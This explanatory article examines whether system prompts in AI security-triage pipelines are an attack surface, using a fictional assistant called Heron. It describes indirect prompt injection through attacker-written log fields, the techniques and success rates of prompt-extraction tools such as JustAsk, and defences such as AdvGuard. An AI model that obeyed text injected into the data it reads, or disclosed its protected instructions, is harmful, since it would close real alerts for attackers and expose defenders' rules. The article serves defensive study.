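# Are system prompts in AI security analysis pipelines a security-sensitive attack surface?

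## What is a system prompt, and where does it sit in a security analysis pipeline?

A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a language model before any user request or data arrives. The same general-purpose model can draft letters, write code or sort security alerts, and the system prompt fits it to one job. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the prompt as a plain-language account of the application's purpose in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and says developers often place it before the model's other input.

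A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, together with the tools it uses. One of these tools is a security information and event management system (SIEM), which stores logs and alerts and lets analysts search them. Triage is the first pass through the alerts to decide which ones deserve a closer look, and SOCs have started to give part of this work to language models. The software around the model, called an analysis pipeline, collects the evidence, gives it to the model, and uses the verdict, summary or proposed action that the model returns.

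Whether the system prompt in a security analysis pipeline needs protection depends on who can read it, who can change it, and whether the model keeps following it while reading text that an attacker wrote. The same prompt can be secure in one of these respects and not in another.

### A triage assistant called Heron

Heron is fictional, as is the online camping gear shop whose SOC built it on a commercial model that another company hosts. Its system prompt, about a page long, instructs the model to act as a first-line analyst, mark each alert "escalate" or "close" with a short reason, and answer in a fixed format that other software can parse. The prompt also names the shop's own vulnerability scanner, which sets off many harmless alerts, and instructs the model to close those alerts.

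Heron can search the SIEM and close low-severity alerts without human approval. It can only propose stronger actions, such as blocking an address at the firewall, and an analyst decides whether to take them. Analysts can also ask it questions in a chat window.

An attacker sends the shop's web server a request that tries to run a database command through the search box. The server logs the time, source address, requested path and user agent. The user agent field normally identifies the browser, but the sender can put any text in it. The SIEM stores the log line, and a detection rule matches it and raises an alert. Heron's pipeline code picks up the alert, looks up how important the server is and whether the source address has a bad reputation, and combines everything into the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. The model may request another search, which the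 code runs before adding the results to the context. When the model returns a verdict, the code either closes the alert or puts it in an analyst's queue.

| Step | Who can write the text | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Web request and log line | The stranger chooses the path and user agent; the server adds the time and source address | Server administrators, SIEM users |
| Alert in the SIEM | Rule authors write the name and severity; the stranger's fields come along unchanged | SOC analysts, programs with SIEM access |
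| Background on server and address | IT staff and the threat-intelligence supplier | SOC analysts, the pipeline |
| System prompt | Engineers with edit rights to Heron's configuration | Those engineers, the pipeline, the model's host |
| Assembled context | Pipeline code, out of all the rows above | The model, its host, anyone with access to the pipeline's own logs |
| Verdict and reason | The model, under the influence of the whole context | Analysts, the ticketing software |
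| Action | Pipeline code for closing an alert, an analyst for a block | SOC analysts; the stranger may notice a block |

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the log fields that an attacker can fill: user agents, web paths, request payloads, DNS names, attempted usernames, and the raw message that contains them. An attacker can put text in a log without breaking in, because the log is meant to record hostile traffic. The request that carries the attack can also include text telling the model how to judge that request.

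Published prototypes are structured much like Heron. The triage agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds asset importance and threat intelligence to each alert, has a locally run model return "escalate" or "close" with a rationale, and is limited to read-only actions. It judged all six of its test alerts correctly, but six is too few to say much about accuracy. The agents in *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) are closer to taking action. They assess containment steps and write reports, which the pipeline compiles for automated response platforms. That design also addresses the right-hand column of the table by replacing IP addresses with consistent stand-ins before the model receives them and restoring the real ones before a search runs.

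How much hostile text enters the context depends partly on how the assistant investigates. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five designs, including a single pass with a few searches and a loop in which each result guides the next step. Heron uses a loop, so each extra search can add more hostile text.

### How the messages become one sequence

Chat models take their input as a list of messages, each labeled with a role that identifies its source. OpenAI's format guide for its gpt-oss models documents five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. For Heron's alert, the developer message contains the page of instructions, and the user message contains the request to triage the alert. The model's request for a SIEM search is an assistant message, and the log lines the search returns are a tool message.

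"System prompt" here means the developer's standing instructions, whichever message carries them, because the text is what matters for security. In the gpt-oss format, the developer message holds what most people call a system prompt, and the system message holds settings such as the current date and how much reasoning the model should do. Other formats put the developer's instructions in the system message.

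Rendering software joins the list of messages into one continuous text before the model receives it. For each message, the software writes an opening marker, the name of the role, a marker that ends the header, the content, and a closing marker. It also converts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. The model therefore receives one long row of numbers, in which the SOC's instructions come early and the stranger's user agent comes later. Each message's role is represented by a few more tokens in the same row.

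### Why a role label is not an access right

Model developers train their models to give these labels weight. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information.

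The Model Spec treats unquoted plain text in a user message as a possible user instruction, so a pipeline that pastes raw logs there presents text that outsiders wrote as the user's own. The simplest setup that Pandey and Bhujang tested worked this way. Its system prompt only assigned a role, and its code flattened each log into a string of field names and values and pasted it into the user message. The Spec does ask the model to guess where pasted material begins and ends, but OpenAI warns that without clear formatting it can be "extremely difficult" for the model to tell injected instructions from the developer's own. OpenAI advises developers to put such data in a dedicated block for untrusted text or, failing that, in a structured format such as JSON.

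Even if Heron's engineers do this properly and no log entry can counterfeit a role marker, the label still works differently from a file permission. When a program asks an operating system to open a file, the system checks the program's rights and refuses if they are missing, however the request is worded. Heron has no such check between its context and its verdict. Every token in the row can affect the model's output, including those in the stranger's field, and the label only changes how likely the model is to act on them. NIST traces many attacks on language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions don't arrive in separate channels. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that a database can keep commands and data apart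 because it processes them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token.

There is also some evidence from inside the models. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. They found that this role depends more on the text's style than on its label, so a command in a tool result is internally represented as a user's request if it reads like one. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed. This doesn't prove that role confusion causes attacks to succeed, but an attack based on the same idea, which planted forged reasoning in the model's own style, succeeded 60% of the time against leading models.

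Pandey and Bhujang found that labeling log fields as untrusted data made injected text succeed less often on average but did not stop it. OpenAI describes its ranking of instructions as a rule for how the model should behave. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the model "is instructed to prioritize" higher-ranking instructions, and according to the Spec, production models do not yet fully follow it. A SOC should rely on the ranking about as much as it would rely on an employee to carry out assigned duties.

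### Injection, extraction and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is the attempt to override an application's instructions with text that the model receives as input. In direct injection, the attacker enters that text as a user, like a contractor who tries to get Heron to ignore its rules through the chat window. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in data that the model will read later, like the stranger with the user agent field, and may never use the application.

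Prompt extraction and jailbreaking are attack goals. Prompt extraction aims to recover the hidden system prompt, and a close paraphrase counts as success because the value usually lies in what the instructions tell the model to do. Jailbreaking aims to get past a model's behavioural or safety restrictions, for instance to make it write something it would normally refuse. Usage varies, and NIST classifies jailbreaking under direct prompting attacks but also describes a jailbreak as something an attacker can inject to override a system prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) separates the terms by objective and adds that injection or jailbreak techniques can help with extraction, but success at one goal doesn't establish success at another.

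The distinction matters in practice for Heron because the stranger who wants an alert closed does not need to learn the system prompt or make the model say anything forbidden. A safety filter for harmful output would not flag "Close" because it is an ordinary answer.

### The confused deputy

Heron has the right to close alerts, which the stranger lacks. Since the 1980s, people in computer security have called this arrangement a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that someone else induces to misuse its authority on their behalf.

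The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave the compiler permission to write files there. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

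No single piece of code was obviously at fault. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and Hardy traced the problem to its inability to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for that file.

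Heron also acts for more than one party. Its permissions come from the SOC, but much of what it reads comes from outsiders. David C thinks the comparison holds up to a point, but that language models are a worse case. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, he argues, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it does. He cites a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's information, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop Heron from closing alerts, because outsiders helped to write almost every log it reads. It is unclear whether a SOC would accept an assistant that can only advise.

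### Confidentiality, integrity and authority

A system prompt has confidentiality if only the intended people can read it. It has integrity if the text in use is the text its owners approved. Its authority, in the sense used from here on, is whether the model goes on following it despite hostile data in the context. (This differs from authority in Hardy's sense, which is a program's permission to do things.)

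Heron can lose any one of these and keep the others. If the shop published the prompt on its website, the prompt would no longer be confidential, but the model might still handle every alert as instructed. If the stranger's user agent gets an alert closed, authority has failed, even though nobody has read or altered the prompt. If somebody quietly adds an address to the scanner exception, integrity has failed but authority has not, because the model still follows the prompt. A more obedient model would follow the bad instruction more reliably.

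The system prompt is an asset, meaning something with an owner and some value, and Nayan and colleagues treat its protected portions as one. An attack surface, by contrast, is the set of points where an attacker can supply input to a system, read from it or alter it. The assembled context is an attack surface because outsiders' text enters there, and restricting access to the prompt file does not protect against a log line that arrives beside the prompt. The prompt file also has its own attack surface, which consists of the configuration tools and accounts through which people edit it.

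### Who might attack Heron

The attacker with the least access is an outsider who can only cause log entries. Pandey and Bhujang assume this attacker has no credentials, no presence on the internal network, and no way to change logs once the SIEM has them. The attacker knows that a language model is somewhere downstream, but not its exact prompt. In NIST's terms, the attacker has resource control (the ability to modify material the model will ingest) but not query access. Such an outsider threatens the prompt's authority but would find it much harder to read the prompt, because Heron's answers go to the SOC and the outsider sees at most an indirect sign, such as a blocked address. Pandey and Bhujang left out attackers who refine their text after watching the results. They also left out assistants that, like Heron, have tools, and they expect those to be more exposed.

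An attacker may be a user who can query the assistant and read its answers. At the camping shop, this might be a curious analyst, a contractor, or someone who has stolen an analyst's login. Nayan and colleagues model this attacker as a remote client who can send any number of questions and adjust each one based on earlier replies, but who cannot see inside the model or modify the system that runs it. The main risk is to confidentiality, though the chat window also allows direct injection. Their study excludes attacks that arrive through documents or tools, so its results don't show whether a defence would work against the stranger's log line.

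The remaining attacker can edit Heron's configuration, either as an insider with legitimate access or as an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account. This attacker can read the system prompt directly and doesn't need injection, because they can write the instructions they want into the prompt itself.

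## How can an outsider recover a system prompt, and can that be prevented?

To extract Heron's system prompt from the model, an attacker must be able to ask it questions and read its answers. The contractor at the chat window can do both, unlike the stranger who writes to the web log. But the prompt is also stored as ordinary text in software, log files and other companies' systems, where someone can copy it without using the model.

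### Why a model can repeat its own instructions

The system prompt must be in the model's context to have any effect. Heron must be able to quote suspicious log lines to an analyst, and the same ability lets it quote its instructions. Nothing in how the model works makes it impossible to repeat a sentence that the model can use.

Developers mostly rely instead on training models to refuse requests for hidden instructions, which only works if the model recognises such a request. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. The request can take a form that the refusal training didn't cover, such as an odd output format. It can also create a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to withhold, for example by giving a respectable reason for asking.

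Heron's explanations can also leak its instructions, even if it refuses to reveal the prompt. If the contractor asks why Heron closed a certain alert, a truthful answer is that the alert came from the shop's own scanner, which reveals the scanner exception. By asking enough questions like this, the contractor could learn most of what the instructions say, though not their wording. The SOC can't simply switch off these explanations, because analysts need them.

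### From hand-written requests to automated search

Nayan and colleagues trace these attacks to Perez and Ribeiro, who in 2022 studied prompt leaking as one aim of prompt injection. In 2024, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito systematically tested whether models' outputs revealed protected prompts. PLeak, also from 2024, searches for effective queries on stand-in models and then reuses them on the real target. Raccoon, a benchmark from the same year, covers 14 categories of extraction strategy. LeakAgent (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model.

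PLeak and Raccoon apply the same strategy to every target, but JustAsk, built by Zheng and colleagues, chooses each step based on what has worked so far on the model it is attacking. The idea came from a small experiment in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, printed its system prompt when they asked for it. Its subagents, helpers with prompts of their own, refused the same request until Claude Code used a strategy designed for extraction.

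JustAsk works from a fixed list of 28 techniques, 14 of them single messages and 14 of them patterns for a longer conversation. Before each attempt, it gives every technique a score:

score = r + c × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times JustAsk has tried it, N is the total number of attempts across all techniques, and c is a constant that Zheng and colleagues set to √2. The second term raises the scores of techniques that have been tried less often. After ten attempts, a technique that worked in three of five tries scores about 1.56, and one that failed in its only try scores about 2.15, so JustAsk tries the second technique again. JustAsk learns which techniques to use on a given model, but it doesn't change the techniques themselves.

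Zheng and colleagues tested JustAsk on 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. They allowed 20 attempts per model, and by their criterion JustAsk succeeded on all 41. It took an average of 4.8 turns for models available only through an API, 2.4 for models with downloadable weights, and 1.3 for community fine-tunes. By their count, a single question inviting the model to describe its own guidelines was enough for 33 models, and the other eight needed a longer conversation. That count is somewhat doubtful because it puts Perplexity's Sonar Pro among the 33, yet in their own log of the attempts on that model, direct approaches kept failing.

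### A model can be consistent and wrong

When the true prompt was secret, Zheng and colleagues could not check an extraction against it, so they compared extractions with each other. They used an embedding model to turn each extracted text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, then measured how close two texts were in meaning by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which has a maximum of 1. Their consistency score averages the similarity between repeated attempts with the same technique and the similarity between attempts with different techniques.

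An extraction counted as a success if its score reached 0.7, and the success rate depends heavily on that threshold. It is 100% at 0.7, 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80, and 46.3% at 0.85.

A stricter threshold wouldn't fix the main weakness, though. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right name under any technique. Their extractions still counted as successes. It seems unlikely that eleven hidden prompts name the wrong company, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained other models' output. Stable answers about the guidelines could come from training in the same way.

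They also rated 68% of the extractions as weak, meaning a basic identity plus general principles about being helpful, honest and harmless, which almost any assistant would produce about itself. Only Grok produced verbatim text. A model called directly through an API may have no hidden prompt to reveal, because the developer normally supplies one.

Zheng and colleagues did find that the consistency score tracked accuracy in conversations about a known prompt, with a correlation of 0.94. This is decent evidence that the score is reliable when there is a prompt to find, but it doesn't establish whether the score is reliable when there may be no prompt.

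The tests with a known prompt are therefore the ones to rely on:

| Target | Source of the true prompt | Similarity to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's "Explore" subagent | Piebald AI, which decompiled the installed package | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI, which published it | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Open source code | 0.872 |
| Codex CLI | Open source code | 0.671 |
| Four models, three attempts each | A known test prompt of 1,168 tokens | 0.727 to 0.812 |

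These figures measure similarity in meaning, so a score of 0.671 doesn't mean the attacker recovered 67% of the text. But the highest-scoring matches were close enough to be useful. The text extracted from the Explore subagent included its read-only rule and the file operations it must never perform.

In the same tests, JustAsk's automated search often did no better than simpler methods. With three attempts on each of the four models, Raccoon's ready-made templates scored well above JustAsk on DeepSeek V3 (0.950 against 0.752) and Gemini Flash, about the same on Claude Sonnet 4, and lower only on GPT-4o, the hardest target. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request with no technique scored 0.801, and JustAsk beat it only with five attempts instead of three.

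A SOC should expect a determined user to recover the gist of a system prompt, often by simple means. The evidence does not fully support the claim in *Just Ask* that all 41 models revealed their prompts in full or nearly in full.

### Telling the model to keep quiet

The simplest defence is to add a sentence to the prompt that forbids disclosure. Zheng and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Without protection, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the true prompt. The one-sentence ban lowered the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5. A much longer instruction, which described the known types of attack and gave the model a standard refusal, lowered the average to 0.587, which is 18.4% below the unprotected level.

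These reductions are hard to interpret as a measure of secrecy. Zheng and colleagues built the test prompts from their earlier extractions, so the prompts already resembled the way each model describes itself. A model that leaked nothing and described itself in general terms could still score fairly high. Without a score for that case, we can't tell how much of the remaining 0.587 is leakage.

The paper calls 18.4% the practical upper bound for what prompt text can achieve on a hosted model. Testing one long instruction on four models can't establish such a bound, and some evidence suggests that the wording of the rest of the prompt also matters.

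In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system instructions for assistants in fields such as finance and healthcare, each containing something sensitive like an API identifier or a confidential policy. They kept the 46 that none of their seven test models revealed when asked directly. Then they asked the models for the same content as a formatting or encoding task.

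Sahu and colleagues used four classes of request: altered characters, structured data formats, symbol systems such as Morse code, and text laid out like system logs or network traffic. Structured data worked best, with success rates above 70% and often above 90%. Altered characters worked less often. They counted any partial, paraphrased or encoded disclosure as a leak, a broad definition but a reasonable one when the prompt contains a key.

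The seven models included GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4.1-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's strongest systems. Small models still matter to SOCs, which may want to run one locally to keep their logs in-house. An assistant like Heron routinely produces structured data and log excerpts, so a request for output in such a format wouldn't look strange to anyone watching.

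Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each system instruction once, before deployment, as a defence. The rewriting added no rules about particular attacks, yet small changes in wording and structure could cut the attack success rate significantly. This result calls for caution because the same model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the instructions and judged whether the answers leaked them, although human reviewers checked a sample of its judgements.

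PSM (Prompt Sensitivity Minimization), a 2025 method, rewrites the prompt by searching for protective text to append. A language model proposes the text, and the search favours candidates that reduce leakage under a set of test attacks while keeping the assistant's answers close to what they were. Rewriting works with any hosted model because it only edits text, but it leaves the secret in the context, where a new kind of request may still extract it.

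### Guarding the query, the answer or the prompt

Another defence is to screen queries with input classifiers such as PromptGuard and LLM Guard, which inspect each query by itself. They catch blatant requests better than attempts spread over many harmless-looking questions. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, PromptGuard caught about 95% of the queries from the 2024 attack by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, but only about 35% of LeakAgent's. LLM Guard caught about 71% of LeakAgent's queries.

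An output filter compares the answer with the protected prompt and removes any overlap. When Nayan and colleagues ran PLeak against the open model Qwen 2.5, a filter cut exact recovery from 0.95 to 0.11. The recovered text still had a similarity of 0.61 to the original, so much of the meaning got through. The sandwich defence, which places protective instructions before and after the user's query, barely helped on that model, with exact recovery at 0.90.

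PromptKeeper also checks the model's response, using a statistical test of how likely the model was to produce it. If the test points to leakage, PromptKeeper discards the response and generates a new one with a dummy prompt in place of the real one. The new response can't reveal the real prompt because the model no longer has it. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, PromptKeeper kept exact recovery at 0.01 or less on all four models. It requires control over how the model generates text, which not every hosted service offers.

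ProxyPrompt replaces the system prompt with vectors, the form into which a model converts its input before processing it. It uses gradient-based optimisation to find vectors that make the model do the same job while concealing the original wording. Zheng and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it requires access to the model's weights and a way to feed in vectors instead of text. Heron runs on another company's model, so its engineers couldn't use ProxyPrompt unless that company built it in.

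The remaining option is to watch how the queries relate to each other, as Nayan and colleagues' AdvGuard system does.

| What the defence works on | Example | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | PromptGuard, LLM Guard | Incoming queries | Extraction spread over many queries |
| The answer | Output filter | The answer and the protected prompt | Paraphrase |
| The answer | PromptKeeper | Control over text generation | Not available on every hosted model |
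| The prompt's wording | Ban on disclosure, rewriting, PSM | Permission to edit the prompt | The secret stays in the context |
| The prompt's internal form | ProxyPrompt | Access to model weights | Not available to most API customers |
| The sequence of queries | AdvGuard | Ordered queries, sorted by session | Text that arrives outside the queries |

### How AdvGuard links queries together

AdvGuard checks each user query before the model receives it. A small classifier first scores the query on its own, and AdvGuard blocks it if the score exceeds 0.8. Otherwise, AdvGuard adds the query to a graph of the session. It uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier query and links the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Nayan and colleagues derived the threshold from 10,000 harmless queries. They measured each query's similarity to its second-closest neighbour and took the 80th percentile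 of those values, so that most unrelated questions would stay unlinked.

Linked queries form a cluster, and the cluster's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Each new query links to at most one earlier query, so a cluster of 30 queries has 29 links. If every link has a similarity of 0.8, the cluster scores 23.2. Once a cluster reaches 30 queries, AdvGuard uses Grubbs' test, a standard check for outliers, to see whether the cluster's score is unusually high compared with those of other clusters.

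Legitimate users can also produce a high score, for instance by revising the same text twenty or thirty times, so AdvGuard also classifies the cluster's shape. In a chain, each query resembles the previous one, while in a star, many queries resemble the same one. The score is the same for both shapes if the links are equal, since four links of 0.8 always add up to 3.2.

AdvGuard makes the shape explicit by turning every link into a point and connecting two points if their links share a query. The four links of a chain then still form a chain, but the four links of a star all connect to one another. A small neural network, trained on examples of attacks and ordinary use, classifies the result. If it predicts an attack, AdvGuard refuses further queries in that session.

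Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack methods into harmless traffic, with one attack query for every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. When they withheld one attack method from training and tested on it, AdvGuard caught at least 99.9% of the attack queries.

They also tested AdvGuard inside the attack loops of PLeak and LeakAgent, which adjust their queries in response to earlier replies, including refusals. Exact recovery fell from a range of 0.73 to 0.95 to at most 0.01. The four target models, GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, were far weaker than what a SOC would buy today, but this matters less because AdvGuard blocks queries before any model processes them. A more important limit is that the attacks adapted to the replies but were not designed to defeat the graph. Nayan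 and colleagues argue that an attacker who avoided leaving a pattern would need many more queries, but they didn't test this, and they excluded attackers who cooperate across accounts.

The graph may also act too late, because it needs 30 linked queries and JustAsk took 2.8 turns on average. Detecting an attack that short depends entirely on the classifier for single queries. The classifier caught at least 95% of attack queries in one set of tests but 69% in another, where the surrounding traffic was ordinary conversations.

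False alarms would be a bigger problem in a SOC than in these experiments, where one query in ten was an attack. Suppose one in every 1,000 questions to Heron is an extraction attempt. Out of 10,000 questions, AdvGuard might catch all ten attempts but also flag about 340 harmless questions, at a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. The real rate could be higher. The harmless queries in the tests were maths problems, quiz questions and general chat, whereas analysts ask nearly the same thing about one alert after another, and that repetition builds clusters.

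For an analysis pipeline, the larger problem is that the study leaves out attacks through retrieved documents or tools. When Heron triages an alert by itself, no user types anything, so AdvGuard can check only the pipeline's own request. An outsider could plant text in a log line to try to make Heron include its system prompt in a ticket or in a search sent to an outside service, and AdvGuard would never process that text. The outsider would still need some way to read the ticket or search.

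### Copies outside the model

Some products deliver their system prompt to every customer. Piebald AI extracted Claude Code's prompts from the package that users install, and the public code of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI includes their prompts. If Heron's engineers put its prompt into a browser extension for the analysts, anyone with a copy of the extension could read it. Keeping the prompt on a server avoids that particular exposure.

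Pipelines also make their own copies of the system prompt. When Heron closes an alert it should have escalated, an engineer will want to know exactly what the model received, and the obvious solution is to write the whole context to a debug log. The log then contains the system prompt once for every alert, and anyone with access to the log can read it, even without access to Heron's configuration.

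The pipeline also normally sends Heron's instructions outside the organization with every alert, because a hosted model keeps no permanent copy of them. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security firm Dragos, tested what can happen to such requests in transit. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, his team sent nearly two million requests to AI providers from July to November 2026. The team had planted unique, fake web addresses and login credentials in the requests, so any use of one would show that somebody had seen the request. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore sent each secret only once and to only one provider, which let him work out where it had leaked.

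Moore found signs that attackers had compromised at least three hosting providers. The attackers stole a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours, and used them to make tens of thousands of calls. UA.News reports that some of the stolen requests had never reached a model because the provider had rejected them first. Moore concluded that someone was copying the data as it entered the provider's systems. No defence that works on queries or answers could have prevented that copying.

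Some of the exposure happened without a break-in. Companies that resell access to models through a marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging features. Between July and October, systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Some of the requests had gone to US hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models. Cybernews quotes Moore as explaining that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

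OpenRouter, the service Zheng and colleagues used for their experiments, responded by removing three providers. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter also withdrew 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, from its zero-retention option until they pass a check. OpenRouter maintains that the breach did not involve its systems.

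Moore's experiment doesn't show that every provider leaks, as Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out, and it wasn't specifically about system prompts. The thieves used the keys, and nobody knows whether they had any interest in the instructions around them. Still, a system prompt travels in the same request as everything else, so whoever copies the request has the prompt too. If it contains no working link or credential, the theft leaves no trace of the kind that Moore was looking for. (A SOC can plant such a trace in its own prompt on purpose.)

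Moore recommends running models in-house where possible, or else dealing directly with a major provider, and filtering out credentials before a request leaves. These steps make theft in transit less likely, but they don't change what a user can get out of the model by asking. Zheng and colleagues advise defenders to treat system prompts as effectively public. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes similar advice from Rich Harang of Nvidia at the Black Hat security conference: "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it."

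Engineers can keep passwords and keys out of the prompt, and Heron's prompt has none. But it does have the scanner exception, and that rule has to be in the context as long as the model applies it.

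## What does an attacker gain by reading the system prompt?

Anyone who reads Heron's scanner exception learns which alerts the SOC ignores, which seems a good reason to keep the prompt private. OWASP appears to disagree in the best-known guidance on the subject, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It writes that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers shouldn't use it as a security control. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, and this entry comes from its list for applications built on language models.

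OWASP blames what developers store in the prompt or delegate to it. Examples of such mistakes are storing a database password in the prompt and letting the model decide which users may see which records, when someone may manipulate it into a different decision. Fixing those mistakes would remove most of the harm even if everybody could read the prompt. OWASP also doubts that the prompt's contents would stay secret, since users can work out many of the rules by watching how the application responds.

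Researchers who study extraction usually assume the opposite. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the system prompt critical intellectual property, because a competitor who copies it can reproduce a product at almost no cost. That matters little to the camping shop, which doesn't sell Heron. But they also argue that modern prompts describe tools, workflows and safety rules, which helps an attacker plan the next attack, and this argument does apply to a SOC.

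One of OWASP's examples shows where the two views differ. A bank chatbot's system prompt states a transfer limit of $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that a customer who reads it could get around the limit. This only works if the bank relies on the model to enforce the limit, because payment software would block a larger transfer even if the customer knew the number. Heron's scanner exception is different, because an attacker who knows what the SOC ignores benefits even if software applies the exception perfectly.

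In August, OWASP (2026) released a newer edition of the list, which renames the entry Hidden Context Exposure and extends it to tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that users aren't meant to see. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new entry treats exposure as an amplifier of other risks, with a severity that runs from informational to critical. This brings OWASP closer to the extraction researchers, though it still tells developers to assume that attackers can discover the hidden context. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, a summary produced in partnership with OWASP, also says that hidden context should not be the *sole* control for authorization or policy, which leaves room for secrecy as an extra layer.

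The entry also fell from seventh place to eighth, but the ranking isn't enough to determine how much harm exposure does. Three-quarters of its weight comes from practitioners' votes and the rest from a set of recorded incidents.

### Six lines from an early draft

Before the engineers took the key out, a draft of Heron's prompt might have looked like this:

1. You are a first-line security analyst for an online camping shop.
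2. Answer "escalate" or "close" with a one-sentence reason, in JSON.
3. Your tools are search_siem, close_alert and propose_block.
4. Close failed-login alerts with fewer than 20 failures per account in an hour.
5. Close alerts caused by our scanners, 192.0.2.10 and 192.0.2.11.
6. To look up an address's reputation, use the API key EXAMPLE-KEY.

| Line | What an attacker gains from reading it | Where the item should be kept |
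|---|---|---|
| Role | Almost nothing | In the prompt |
| Output format | The words and structure of a verdict | In the prompt, with code that checks every answer |
| Tool names | Actions to aim for in an injection | In the prompt, with permissions enforced in the code that runs the tools |
| Alert threshold | How much activity goes unexamined | In the SIEM's detection rule |
| Trusted scanners | Which sources the SOC ignores | In the asset inventory, which pipeline code consults |
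| API key | Use of the reputation service in the shop's name | In a secrets manager that only the pipeline code can access |

An attacker could guess most of the first two lines without reading the prompt. The published triage prototype described earlier uses the same two verdicts, and an attacker can ask in ordinary English for an alert to be closed.

The tool names are more useful to an attacker. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide to the new OWASP category, describes an attacker who extracts only the tool descriptions. The attacker gets no credential and breaks no rule, but learns real names and parameters to use in later injections. Heron's engineers can't move the names elsewhere because the model needs them to request an action, but they can make the names less useful by having the code behind close_alert refuse to close any alert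 above low severity, whatever the model returns. SecureFlag also recommends keeping authorization requirements and role hints out of the tool descriptions.

The API key is the easiest case to deal with. The model doesn't need it to make its judgement, so the pipeline code can do the lookup and give the model only the result. If the key has already leaked, the shop can cancel it and issue another.

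The jobs in lines 4 and 5 don't need a language model, because the SIEM can count failed logins exactly and pipeline code can compare an address with a list. If the code does the comparison and passes the model only the fact that an alert came from a known scanner, a copy of the prompt no longer reveals the addresses, though the contractor at the chat window can still discover that an exception exists. But the threshold and the list still exist, and someone who finds them in the SIEM or the inventory gains just as much as someone who finds them in the prompt.

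Some of Heron's rules have to stay in the prompt. For example, the shop might want the model to be more suspicious of a 3 a.m. login if the employee has never worked nights and has just changed a supplier's bank details. The SOC uses a language model partly because rules like this are hard to write as code, and the model has to read them to apply them.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it. The modern version of his principle is that a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The key can protect the system because it is random, so nobody can guess it, and because its value is arbitrary, so its owner can easily replace it.

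OWASP's advice applies much the same idea to prompts. Line 6 contains a key in Kerckhoffs's sense and needs protection. The role, the format and the tools are part of the design, and Heron should remain secure even if they become public.

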